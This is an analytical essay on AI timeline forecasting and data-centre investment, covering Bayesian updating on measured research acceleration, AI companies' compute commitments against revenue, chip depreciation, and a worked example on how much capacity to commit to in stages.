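Some forecasts also follow the general mood. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin recalls making a video about why experts' timelines had lengthened during 2025. By the time he published it, many people were already shortening theirs again. Yet since September 2024, the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising two to three times as fast as before, and GPT-5, which many people considered a flop, was on trend. A forecaster who had followed the index would have had less to revise, though Wiblin does not dismiss the change of mood, since Claude Opus 4.5 made agents much more useful in practice.

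### What a short record can show

If a forecaster has been right in three of five independent cases, the 95% interval for their true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%, so the record hardly distinguishes a poor forecaster from an excellent one. Real cases are also not independent. The predictions in AI 2027, for example, mostly depend on the same few companies and models, so one unexpectedly good model can raise the grades of many predictions at once.

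Vague wording further reduces the number of forecasts that can be usefully checked. For example, Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at about 6%. It gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says a more precise one would have been better, along with intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

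The errors also go in both directions. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and the share of code written by AI, but underestimated progress in mathematics and revenue. In a 2025 survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, forecasters underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Adding two years to every forecast would have corrected some of these errors and made others worse. News coverage can hide this because it focuses on whichever error is topical. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports on experts who now say superintelligence could arrive as soon as next year, whereas a year earlier people were talking about timelines getting longer.

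### Updating on a measured acceleration of 2

A practical rule is to write down, before a result arrives, how likely each possible result would be if the forecast were true and if it were false. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2028. A careful study then measures an acceleration of 2 at a leading company. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(result if automation comes by 2028) / P(result if it does not)

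The two middle columns of the table show what this person thinks the true acceleration would be in each case. These views are invented for the example.

| True acceleration | Chance if automation comes by 2028 | Chance if it does not | Relative chance of measuring 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 30% | 70% | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 25% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 30% | 5% | 1 |

The last column allows for measurement error. METR would not be surprised if the true figure at Anthropic were near 1.3 or 3. If there are five chances in six that it lies between them, the error has a standard deviation of about 0.3 on a logarithmic scale. When the true acceleration is x, the relative chance of measuring 2 is then

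exp(−½ × (ln(2/x) / 0.3)²)

Multiplying each middle column by the last one and adding the products gives 0.62 if automation comes by 2028 and 0.37 if it does not. The result is about 1.7 times as likely if automation comes by then. The old odds of 30 to 70 become about 42 to 58, so the forecast rises from 30% to 42%.

If the true acceleration were known to be exactly 2, the ratio would be 6 (30% ÷ 5%) and the forecast would rise to 72%. If the measurement error were only as large as METR's 95% interval implies, the forecast would rise to 61%, but that interval leaves out doubts about the method. Much of the disagreement about how far to update is therefore about how far to trust the measurement. The starting forecast also matters, since the same noisy result raises a sceptic's forecast from 5% to only 8%.

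The same evidence should count only once. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single cause of their November revision, and Patel cites it as well. Someone who has already updated on the report should not update again because these forecasters did, unless they add other evidence or a new argument. If a forecaster's date moves because they repaired a model, people who never relied on that model should not update. Anyone who expects to raise a forecast next month should raise it now, because a predictable change means the current forecast leaves out something the forecaster already believes.

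Greenblatt has followed the main part of this rule. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift, he doubted it, but explained in a post for Redwood Research how his forecasts would change if he came to believe it. His median wait for an Automated Coder would fall from four years to about 1.3, and his median wait for parity in AI R&D, when losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the people, would fall from five years to about 2.5. He also estimated that a fourfold uplift would make overall progress 1.75 times as fast, close to the 1.7 that METR's figures imply. Counted from November 2026, the shorter waits put an Automated Coder in early 2028 and parity in spring 2029. The AI Futures Project, responding largely to the same report, expects the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

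## How data-centre plans are justified by forecasts

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and of what customers will pay for it, influence data-centre spending long before anyone can check them. Data-centre plans are also harder to change than forecasts, because large sites take about two years to build and some contracts for compute run for a decade or more. A company that expects automated researchers in 2028 has to order most of the chips and power to run them before it knows whether it was right.

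### Spending, commitments and revenue

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). For the whole year, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. These forecasts total $720 billion to $740 billion, the same range given in EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). If spending kept growing by 84% a year, it would reach about $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $2.5 trillion in 2028.

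The big cloud companies can no longer pay for all of this with cash from their operations. 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026), a Chinese report on the October earnings, describes customers queuing for computing power and orders stretching into 2028. It also reports negative free cash flow of a kind not seen for years (capital spending exceeded cash from operations) and says Microsoft is issuing debt.

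OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies like these. In 2025 OpenAI spoke of spending $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. It has since given a figure of about $600 billion through 2030, which is about $120 billion a year if spread over the five years from 2026 to 2030.

Anthropic's spending commitments are public because it is preparing to sell shares. They total $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to its amended prospectus of November 2 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Payments will continue for about two decades. Some deals are less binding than their headline value suggests. inter.capital describes a contract with SpaceX worth up to $45 billion, at $1.25 billion a month, that either side can end with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could leave after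 paying less than $4 billion more. Even so, Anthropic warned investors that it might not stay profitable after the second quarter, because payments for compute were coming due (Augment, *Anthropic's S-1*).

The two companies' revenue is much smaller than these sums. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter, 12 times as much as a year earlier, and made an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). In December, Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, but OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

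These figures overstate Anthropic's lead. Axios reported in October that Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not. OpenAI's annualized revenue in September was about $70 billion by Anthropic's method, close to the $68 billion implied by Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

### The forecast that customers will keep buying more

The plans rest on forecasts that customers will keep buying more, that larger training runs will keep producing better models, and that automated researchers will need vast amounts of compute. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, links the first two in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026). She argues that more capable models make better products possible, that better products increase demand and use, and that OpenAI learns from this how to improve the whole system again.

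Anthropic's revenue can grow much more slowly than it has and still support the company's valuation. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, calculates that the valuation of $965 billion requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. To reach that range from its third-quarter pace, revenue would have to grow by 50% to 60% a year, whereas it grew twelvefold over the past year.

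But Anthropic's revenue growth is slowing quickly. Revenue rose 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third. In the spring, Todd considered revenue the hardest benchmark to game. He asked whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year once it had caught up with OpenAI, or slow to OpenAI's three- to fourfold. The third-quarter figure corresponds to 4.6-fold growth a year, much closer to OpenAI's rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', and expects growth to pick up again. Such a recovery would come partly from sales taken from other AI companies, so it would be weak evidence about total demand.

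If the forecast of demand alone proved wrong, Anthropic would have excellent models but be unable to meet its spending commitments. The table compares those commitments, spread evenly over different periods, with revenue held at the third-quarter pace. In the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost 48% of revenue, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of the prospectus.

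| Period of payment | Annual bill | Share of revenue if sales stop growing | Revenue needed to keep the share at 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $90 billion | 132% | $187 billion |
| 15 years | $60 billion | 88% | $124 billion |
| 20 years | $45 billion | 66% | $93 billion |

Actual payments will be uneven, but in every row Anthropic needs higher sales than it has now to keep compute at its present share of revenue. Its customers have committed to very little of the sales it needs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of its compute bill regardless of how much they use. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned, equal to two months of sales at the third-quarter pace. It has been offering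 lower prices in return for fixed multi-year commitments, which would reduce the mismatch.

### The forecast that larger training runs will keep paying off

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stated this forecast unusually explicitly in his essay *Three Observations* (February 2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step in intelligence therefore costs a constant multiple of the previous one, perhaps ten times as much. Altman argued that investment was still justified because the economic value of each step grows even faster than its cost. He saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

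The Epoch Capabilities Index provides strong evidence that training compute and capability are related. The claim about value is a forecast of demand, and no scaling law supports it.

Most of Anthropic's spending on compute already depends on some return from research. Kahn puts the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research and development. The total is 74% of revenue, but the other report gives 48%, so the two reports probably define the costs differently. By either definition, roughly 70% to 80% of the money went on compute that was not serving paying customers.

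If larger training runs were no longer worthwhile but demand held up, Anthropic could stop most of this work and sell the capacity. That would look very profitable for a while. But the price of a given level of performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year, and competitors would catch up with a model that had stopped improving. Anthropic would have to cut its prices while its long-term contracts stayed the same. PitchBook estimates that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was about 44% in the second quarter. If the margin fell below 35%, the company's fair value would drop by 70% to 81%.

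### The forecast that automated researchers will need vast compute

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, envisions "a whole research lab in a data center" (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). Anthropic's plans are similar. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making "closing the loop", which he calls recursive self-improvement, the core of the business plan. He notes that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

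Today's use of research agents is far too small to justify the plans. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in the autumn, at customer prices. If 2,000 researchers each used that much on 250 days a year, the annual bill would be $1.2 billion, or 1% of the $120 billion a year that OpenAI plans to spend on average. The heaviest users would raise the total, but the plans clearly allow for much more than helping the current staff.

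Nor does a large automated workforce necessarily require many more chips. By Chan and colleagues' estimate, OpenAI's existing inference compute may already be enough to run millions of automated researchers. Extra chips would matter most for experiments, and how much they matter depends on whether labour can replace experiments:

- **If it can,** automated researchers could make rapid progress with the chips a company already has. More chips would still help, but a company could reach an intelligence explosion without them.
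- **If it cannot,** every additional chip allows more research, so there is a good reason to build. But progress would then be limited by the supply of chips, and an explosion driven by software alone would be unlikely.

Evidence for an explosion in software progress is often evidence against an urgent need for chips to bring it about, so investors have reason to be wary of a plan that promises both. Both can still be true in intermediate cases, or if companies are racing and a lead of a few months is very valuable.

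If only this forecast failed, the builders would lose less than in the other two cases, because the same kinds of chips can run models for customers and train ordinary models. Those who had invested in the expectation of faster AI progress would lose most. A company that had counted on automated research to deliver much better products by 2030 would have to reach its revenue target with products that improved more slowly, which would make its longest contracts harder to justify.

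### What Anthropic tells investors about acceleration

A company can be liable for misleading investors in its prospectus, so the prospectus is a useful check on what executives say elsewhere. In November, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to its prospectus that it had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Anthropic's prospectus describes acceleration as both a plan and a danger. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a warning that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. This could lead to safety incidents, intervention by regulators and damage to the company's reputation. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

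Investors face the risk that the forecast of automation is correct and Anthropic still runs short of money. Suppose automated research works so well that Anthropic, or a government, delays the next model for six months to make it safe. Anthropic's revenue would suffer, but it would still owe most of its compute bill. At $45 billion to $90 billion a year, six months of payments would be $22.5 billion to $45 billion. Fixed commitments also make a delay more expensive for the company that must decide whether to delay. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

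The warnings give little idea of how likely any of this is, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and have little reason to leave any out. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Even so, Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger and presents alignment problems as ordinary business matters.

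### Warnings of overbuilding

Central banks worry that if AI disappoints, lenders as well as shareholders would lose money. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the big technology companies, mostly as debt.

A rough calculation shows why critics doubt that revenue can catch up. If everything the four big companies buy in 2026 lasted five years, depreciation would cost them about $146 billion a year, before electricity, staff or profit. OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in roughly $120 billion a year, and spending in 2027 will add to the annual cost. The comparison overstates the gap in some ways, because buildings last much longer than five years and the companies also use the equipment for advertising, search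 and thousands of other cloud customers. It still shows that current AI revenue cannot pay for construction at this pace.

Another worry is that suppliers are funding their own customers. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon can then report large orders that its own money helps to pay for. The investment covers at most a third of the spending, so Anthropic has to find most of it from customers and other investors. But if demand for Claude collapsed, Amazon would lose a major customer and much of the value of its Anthropic shares at the same time. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes The Register's related concern that Anthropic depends on competitors for much of its computing power.

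Another criticism is that adoption will be slow. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. A hospital or bank may need years to change how it works, even if a suitable model already exists. Chips bought to meet their future demand could be out of date by the time it arrives.

### The builders' replies

The builders' best evidence is that compute is scarce now. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic returned to an operating loss. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than compute under its long-term contracts. Anthropic would have broken even if the short-notice compute had cost 12% less. This suggests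 that it had committed to too little compute in advance rather than too much.

The cloud companies' results suggest the same. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes strong demand for AI alongside enormous spending. Todd noted in the spring that the price of renting a chip had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year, and argued that it could go much higher. An Nvidia H100 rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten AI workers of GPT-5's ability, while American office workers earn about $50 an hour. If AI came to match office workers, a company that owned chips could profit greatly.

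The spending of Anthropic's customers also somewhat weakens the argument about slow adoption, because it shows that some organizations change quickly. Customers who were already paying a year ago now spend about nine times as much, and about 250 customers each spend more than $10 million a year. Anthropic also had about $131 billion in cash, enough to pay for one and a half to three years of its commitments even if they earned nothing.

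These replies are convincing for the next year or two but much weaker for the 2030s, when many of the contracts will still be running. A shortage in 2026 shows that companies underestimated demand for that year, and they may respond by building too much for 2029.

### The circle between investment and forecasts

Forecasters extrapolate the growth of compute, which depends on investors paying for it. Investors pay partly because forecasters expect more compute to produce more capable AI. For example, Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast of time horizons on OpenAI's own projection of its spending to 2030. Their forecast already assumes that OpenAI will spend this money, so it isn't an independent test of whether the spending is justified.

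In some conditions this makes a forecast self-fulfilling. Suppose that time horizons double every seven months while compute grows fourfold a year, and that the two growth rates are proportional, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. If investors expect time horizons to keep doubling every seven months, they pay for fourfold growth in compute, and the forecast comes true. If they expect doublings every 14 months, they pay only for compute to double each year. That is half the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, so time horizons double every 14 months, and this forecast comes true too. A forecast's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of which level of investment was wise.

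This can happen only if money is what limits compute and compute is what limits capability. Neither condition holds fully. Shortages of memory chips and power already limit growth, and investors' confidence cannot quickly increase the supply of either. Time horizons have also grown faster since 2024 than compute alone would explain, so part of the progress does not depend on how much investors spend.

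Investors who believe in capable AI can help create it by financing the chips, but their belief cannot make customers pay for it, and the AI may earn less than the chips cost. A forecast of capability can therefore come true and still be a bad reason to invest. When that happens, the accuracy of the technical forecast hides the weakness of the commercial one, at least until the money runs out. Investors' belief also cannot change how hard new ideas are to find, and that difficulty determines whether automated research speeds itself up.

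Cloud companies cite their order books as proof of demand. But Anthropic alone has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent company, Microsoft and SpaceX, based on its own expectations. An analyst who lists Anthropic's forecast, its commitments and the cloud companies' orders as three reasons for confidence is counting the same evidence three times. Revenue from customers who do not sell compute to AI companies is better evidence because it is independent of these deals.

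A practical solution is to make the forecast depend on the spending. Whitfill and colleagues provide an online tool that lets anyone enter a path for compute spending and uses their equations to predict the resulting time horizons. An investor could enter the planned path and one with half as much growth. The difference between the two results is the expected gain from the extra spending, and the investor can then ask what customers would pay for it.

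### How governments use the forecasts

Governments face the same problem when they plan electricity supply, because power plants and transmission lines can take longer to build than data centres. The usual planning figures in the United States come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. It estimated that data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7% to 12% by 2028. The laboratory based this range largely on how many AI chips it expected companies to install, so governments that plan with these figures are using companies' investment plans as a forecast of demand.

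The US Department of Energy assumed in its *Resource Adequacy Report* of July 2025 that data centres would add 50 gigawatts of demand by 2030, and concluded that closing power plants as planned would make blackouts far more likely. OpenAI alone would need about 50 gigawatts by the end of 2028 if it kept quadrupling its compute every year. The department's figure is therefore much too low unless OpenAI's growth slows considerably, as the company's own forecasts imply it will.

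AI companies also make their case directly to governments. In a submission to the White House, OpenAI said that scientific discovery depends on compute, as it does on particle accelerators and telescopes. This is a reasonable argument for giving scientists access to compute, but it does not show how many gigawatts of demand a region should prepare for.

If a utility builds for data centres that never open, its other customers may have to pay for the unused equipment. To limit this risk, Ohio's regulators ruled in July 2025 that large new data centres supplied by AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests for power then fell from more than 30 gigawatts to 13. Some developers had probably requested the same capacity in several places, and others were unwilling to commit to paying for the power they had forecast they would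 need. The remaining requests are a better guide to demand because developers now pay more if they overestimate, though they may still be overconfident.

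## Deciding how much data-centre capacity to commit to

Like a developer that reserves power in Ohio, an AI company that signs a long lease for computing power has to pay even for what it does not use. It has to decide now how much to lease, but it will learn how much of that capacity customers want only when it opens.

### Lead times and chip life

The site takes longest, about two years, and Epoch AI notes that bare land is no substitute for a site that already has permits and a large power connection. Chips come later, in batches. In a deal that supplies Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, lenders expect to release their money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. Anthropic has leased those chips for five years. Fluidstack, which provides the buildings, has leased one of the buildings for ten years, so rent will be due for five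 years after the chip lease ends, and nobody has ordered the chips that would be used there in that period.

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the initial cost as high as $50 billion.

The annual cost depends heavily on how long the chips stay worth running. Suppose $25 billion of the $38 billion buys servers and networking equipment, and the rest buys buildings and power equipment that last 15 years. Before interest, the data centre costs $5.9 billion a year if the chips last six years, but $10.1 billion if they last three.

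Companies and their critics disagree about how many years the cost of servers should be spread over. Alphabet and Microsoft use six years, up from three in 2020, while Amazon went back to five for some equipment, according to Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates* (2025). The investor Michael Burry called lengthening the period a common fraud. In *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026), Cooper discusses an estimate that the industry will understate depreciation by $176 billion over three years, but is not persuaded that the companies' assumptions are unreasonable.

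Chips physically last longer than either side assumes. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that cloud companies have retired old models after seven to nine years, and that one research cluster replaced fewer than 1% of its chips a year. The critics mean economic life, which ends when a chip's revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and the cost of capital. Fortune (2026) reports an analysis that puts this at about three years. Newer chips can also replace old ones that still work, because a site with limited power earns more by using it for better chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so old chips may fall behind faster at this work than their raw speed suggests.

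Prices for Nvidia's H100 can support either a long or a short estimate of a chip's useful life. According to *Selling ice, pricing time*, the price of a used H100 had fallen about 85% from its peak, while rental prices rose about 20% into 2026. Rental prices matter more to a company that plans to keep using its chips than to one that may have to sell them, which should give more weight to resale prices. Assuming a useful life of six years is defensible while compute is scarce, but a buyer should check that it could still afford the chips if that life were only three years.

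### The falling price of capability

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They calculated the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks at different dates. If revenue from the same tasks fell at that rate, tasks that bring in $1 billion today would bring in about $6 million in two years, when capacity ordered now opens. The cost falls fastest just after AI first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

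*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. Capability-adjusted list prices per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and did not fall in the last six months of that period. Over two years, a 40% annual decline cuts the price of the same capability by a factor of 2.8, compared with 169 at Roodman and Bye's rate.

Much of the gap arises because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu tracks the whole range of models on sale. New models tend to launch at about the same price as the ones they surpass, so a company that keeps releasing leading models can roughly hold its prices, while one that falls behind faces something closer to the 13-fold decline. A revenue forecast for 2029 therefore depends partly on how the company is expected to rank among its competitors.

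### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. In December 2026 a company orders capacity that will open in January 2029 and commits to five years of payments for it. Each dollar spent on compute can support at most two dollars of revenue. The company has $60 billion in cash, cannot raise more, and fails if the cash runs out. The example leaves out interest, taxes and all other costs.

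| Scenario | Probability | Revenue available each year, 2029 to 2033 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research largely automated within two years | 30% | 100, 250, 400, 400, 400 |
| Steady growth | 50% | 50, 90, 130, 170, 210 |
| Stall | 20% | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |

The company can commit to spending $20 billion, $40 billion or $80 billion a year. The largest commitment would cost $400 billion over the five years and provide enough capacity to earn up to $160 billion a year. With steady growth, it would bring in $590 billion over that period (50 + 90 + 130 + 160 + 160), for a profit of $190 billion.

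| Annual commitment | Profit if research is automated | Profit with steady growth | Profit in a stall | Expected profit | Chance of insolvency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion | $90 billion | 0% |
| $40 billion | $200 billion | $170 billion | −$50 billion | $135 billion | 0% |
| $80 billion | $340 billion | $190 billion | −$250 billion | $147 billion | 20% |

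The largest commitment has the highest expected profit, but in a stall it loses $50 billion a year and the company runs out of cash in 2030. With the middle commitment, the company survives a stall with $10 billion left. It gives up only 8% of its expected profit to remove the risk of insolvency.

The owners may still prefer the largest commitment. If the company fails, they lose their $60 billion, and its lenders and suppliers lose the other $190 billion. The expected profit rises to $185 billion when only the owners' share of the losses is counted.

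Lenders charge for this risk. Most of the debt in Anthropic's chip deal pays 5.75% interest, and Broadcom, a supplier that gains from the deal, has promised to cover part of any loss on that debt. The debt without that promise, which is also repaid later, pays 8.5%. If these lenders lost everything in a default, the difference in interest would compensate them for a default risk of about 12% over five years.

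Timing matters more than it appears from the table. If steady growth came a year late, revenue from 2029 to 2033 would be $30 billion, $50 billion, $90 billion, $130 billion and $170 billion. The largest commitment would still make a profit of $60 billion over the five years, but the company would run out of cash in 2030, before the profitable years. If revenue instead grew on time but levelled off at $100 billion a year, less than half the level forecast for 2033, the five-year profit would be lower, at $40 billion, but the company would always have at least $30 billion in cash.

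If there is an even chance of that one-year delay, the company's risk of insolvency under the largest commitment rises from 20% to 45%. That commitment's expected profit falls to about $115 billion, even if somebody rescues the company whenever growth arrives late. The middle commitment now also has the higher expected profit, at about $123 billion.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei made a similar argument when speaking to Patel in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, enough in theory to pay for $1 trillion of compute a year. But revenue would be only $100 billion if the growth came a year late, or $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. Amodei said that a company committed to buying $1 trillion of compute would go bankrupt in either case,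 and that even $800 billion of revenue would not save it.

Patel objected that a company expecting AI with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners within a few years should want as much compute as it could get, and could use any surplus for research. Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how soon revenue would follow, which might take a year or two, or conceivably five. He also thought research would gain little from having $1 trillion of compute a year instead of $300 billion. His caution therefore depends on both how long the technology takes to arrive and how long revenue takes to follow, since a company that correctly predicts the technology's arrival can still be ruined if the revenue comes too late.

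Anthropic committed to too little capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages, and by the third quarter Anthropic's revenue was about 60% above the tenfold path. A trillion-dollar order might still have been too risky, because revenue growth was slowing by then.

### Building in stages

A company can commit to some capacity now and decide on the rest later. In the example, it could commit to $40 billion a year and pay another $5 billion to reserve land and power for a second site of the same size. At the end of 2029, if that year's revenue was at least $50 billion, it would go ahead with the second site, which would open in January 2032. Otherwise it would let the reservation lapse.

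The expected profit to the end of 2033 is then $194 billion, compared with $147 billion for ordering everything now, and none of the three scenarios leads to insolvency. Waiting costs the company $65 billion if research is automated early, but gains it $55 billion if growth is steady, because the company does not pay for capacity before customers need it. Even if the second site costs 50% more per year, the expected profit is $162 billion. These figures leave out a new risk from the second site's five-year contract, which would run until the end of 2036.

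Unlike these options, the stages in Anthropic's chip deal protect the lenders, by keeping the size of the loan in line with the equipment that secures it. Anthropic's cancellable contract with SpaceX gives it more freedom to change its plans.

### What else changes the answer

**Spare capacity.** In a stall, the company with the largest commitment would spend $65 billion a year on compute that brings in no revenue. It could survive until the end of 2033 if it rented out that compute for nearly 60% of what the compute costs. That is plausible if only its own sales have stalled, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute does not go to frontier AI, so there are other possible customers. But if demand stalls everywhere, many companies will have spare capacity at once. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* makes a similar point about used chips, whose potential buyers are largely the same companies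 that would be selling.

**Rivals' purchases.** Patel thought a race made extra compute worth having, because a rival that buys far more could take the company's customers if automation comes early. Amodei answered that the rival might go bankrupt first. Large orders by rivals also raise chip prices now and add to the glut after a stall. Amodei guessed that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and might build 300 in 2029, at $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt. The capacity added in 2029 would cost at least $3 trillion a year at those rates, so even a company with a modest order may be affected by the chip prices and glut that its rivals' orders create.

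**Better algorithms.** If a new method cuts the compute needed per task by a factor of k, and the company lowers its prices by the same factor, its total need for compute changes by a factor of

k^(ε − 1)

where ε is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. With a tenfold improvement, the company needs twice as much compute if ε is 1.3 and half as much if ε is 0.7. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* expects cheaper AI to increase total spending, which requires ε to be above 1. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year while prices have fallen, but its models have also become more capable, so this growth does not reveal ε.

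If rules or agreements paused AI development and delayed revenue in the automation scenario by two years, the largest commitment would bankrupt the company in 2030, even though this scenario was otherwise its best case. The effect would be milder if sales of existing models kept growing during the pause. A company that thinks a pause is likely could ask for contracts that let it postpone payments if the law forbids it to train or release a model.

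### The GATE model

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, calculates how much the world should invest in AI. Investment in chips and research raises effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. Output grows, and part of it goes back into AI. An imaginary planner who controls the whole economy chooses the investment path that is best for a typical household over time, given that expanding the stock of chips quickly costs extra.

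In the model in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the planner would have invested $25 trillion in 2025, about 24% of world output. The four big cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 is about 3% of that. The figure is so high because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, which can make it worth spending a great deal to reach full automation sooner.

In an optional part of GATE, the planner is uncertain which of several curves relates compute to automation. The curves are identical at first, but all except one level off before full automation. The planner can rule out a curve only when compute passes the point where that curve levels off. A company faces the same difficulty, because early results may look the same whether full automation or a stall follows.

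Potlogea and Ho ran GATE with a planner who believes there is an even chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks. They also assumed that developers capture only part of the benefits of their research. Investment still came to about 15% of world output. But automation actually goes on to reach all tasks in every simulation, so the simulations don't cover what happens to investors after a stall.

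The economist Golub praised GATE in a review but criticised it for treating the relationship between human and AI work as fixed. He also noted that it leaves out harms such as loss of control over weapons, which could make slower development better for society. Potlogea and Ho themselves thought GATE's default forecast of 23% world growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

The main problem with using GATE to guide a company's decision is that it models the choices of a planner who cannot go bankrupt, in an economy without competing firms, prices or interest rates. GATE offers some support for the view that the world invests too little in AI, but that is not a reason for one company to choose the largest commitment.

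### What to measure before each stage

The company cannot tell late growth from a stall by revenue alone, because in the example both bring in $30 billion in 2029. It therefore also needs evidence about the technology. Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that AI companies could take and share, including the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produces. If these keep rising while revenue is flat, revenue growth is more likely to be late than absent, and the company has reason to extend its reservation rather than drop it.

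| Measurement | Reason to hold back the next stage |
|---|---|
| Revenue per dollar of compute, and how much of it customers have committed to | Present capacity is not full, or customers could leave at short notice |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency, and AI's share of technical advances | Both level off over several new models |
| Price customers pay per completed task, compared with rivals' prices | The company has to cut prices to keep its customers |
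| Rental price of the previous generation of chips | It falls too low to cover much of the cost of spare capacity |
| Delivery dates for power, buildings and chips | One of them slips, so that payments would start before revenue |
| Cash left if revenue comes a year late | It runs out before the late revenue arrives |

A company that fails the cash test should not go on to the next stage, whatever the other measurements show, because it may not survive until its forecast comes true. In the example, the $80 billion commitment passes the test only if the company starts with more than $80 billion in cash, which is at least $20 billion more than it has.
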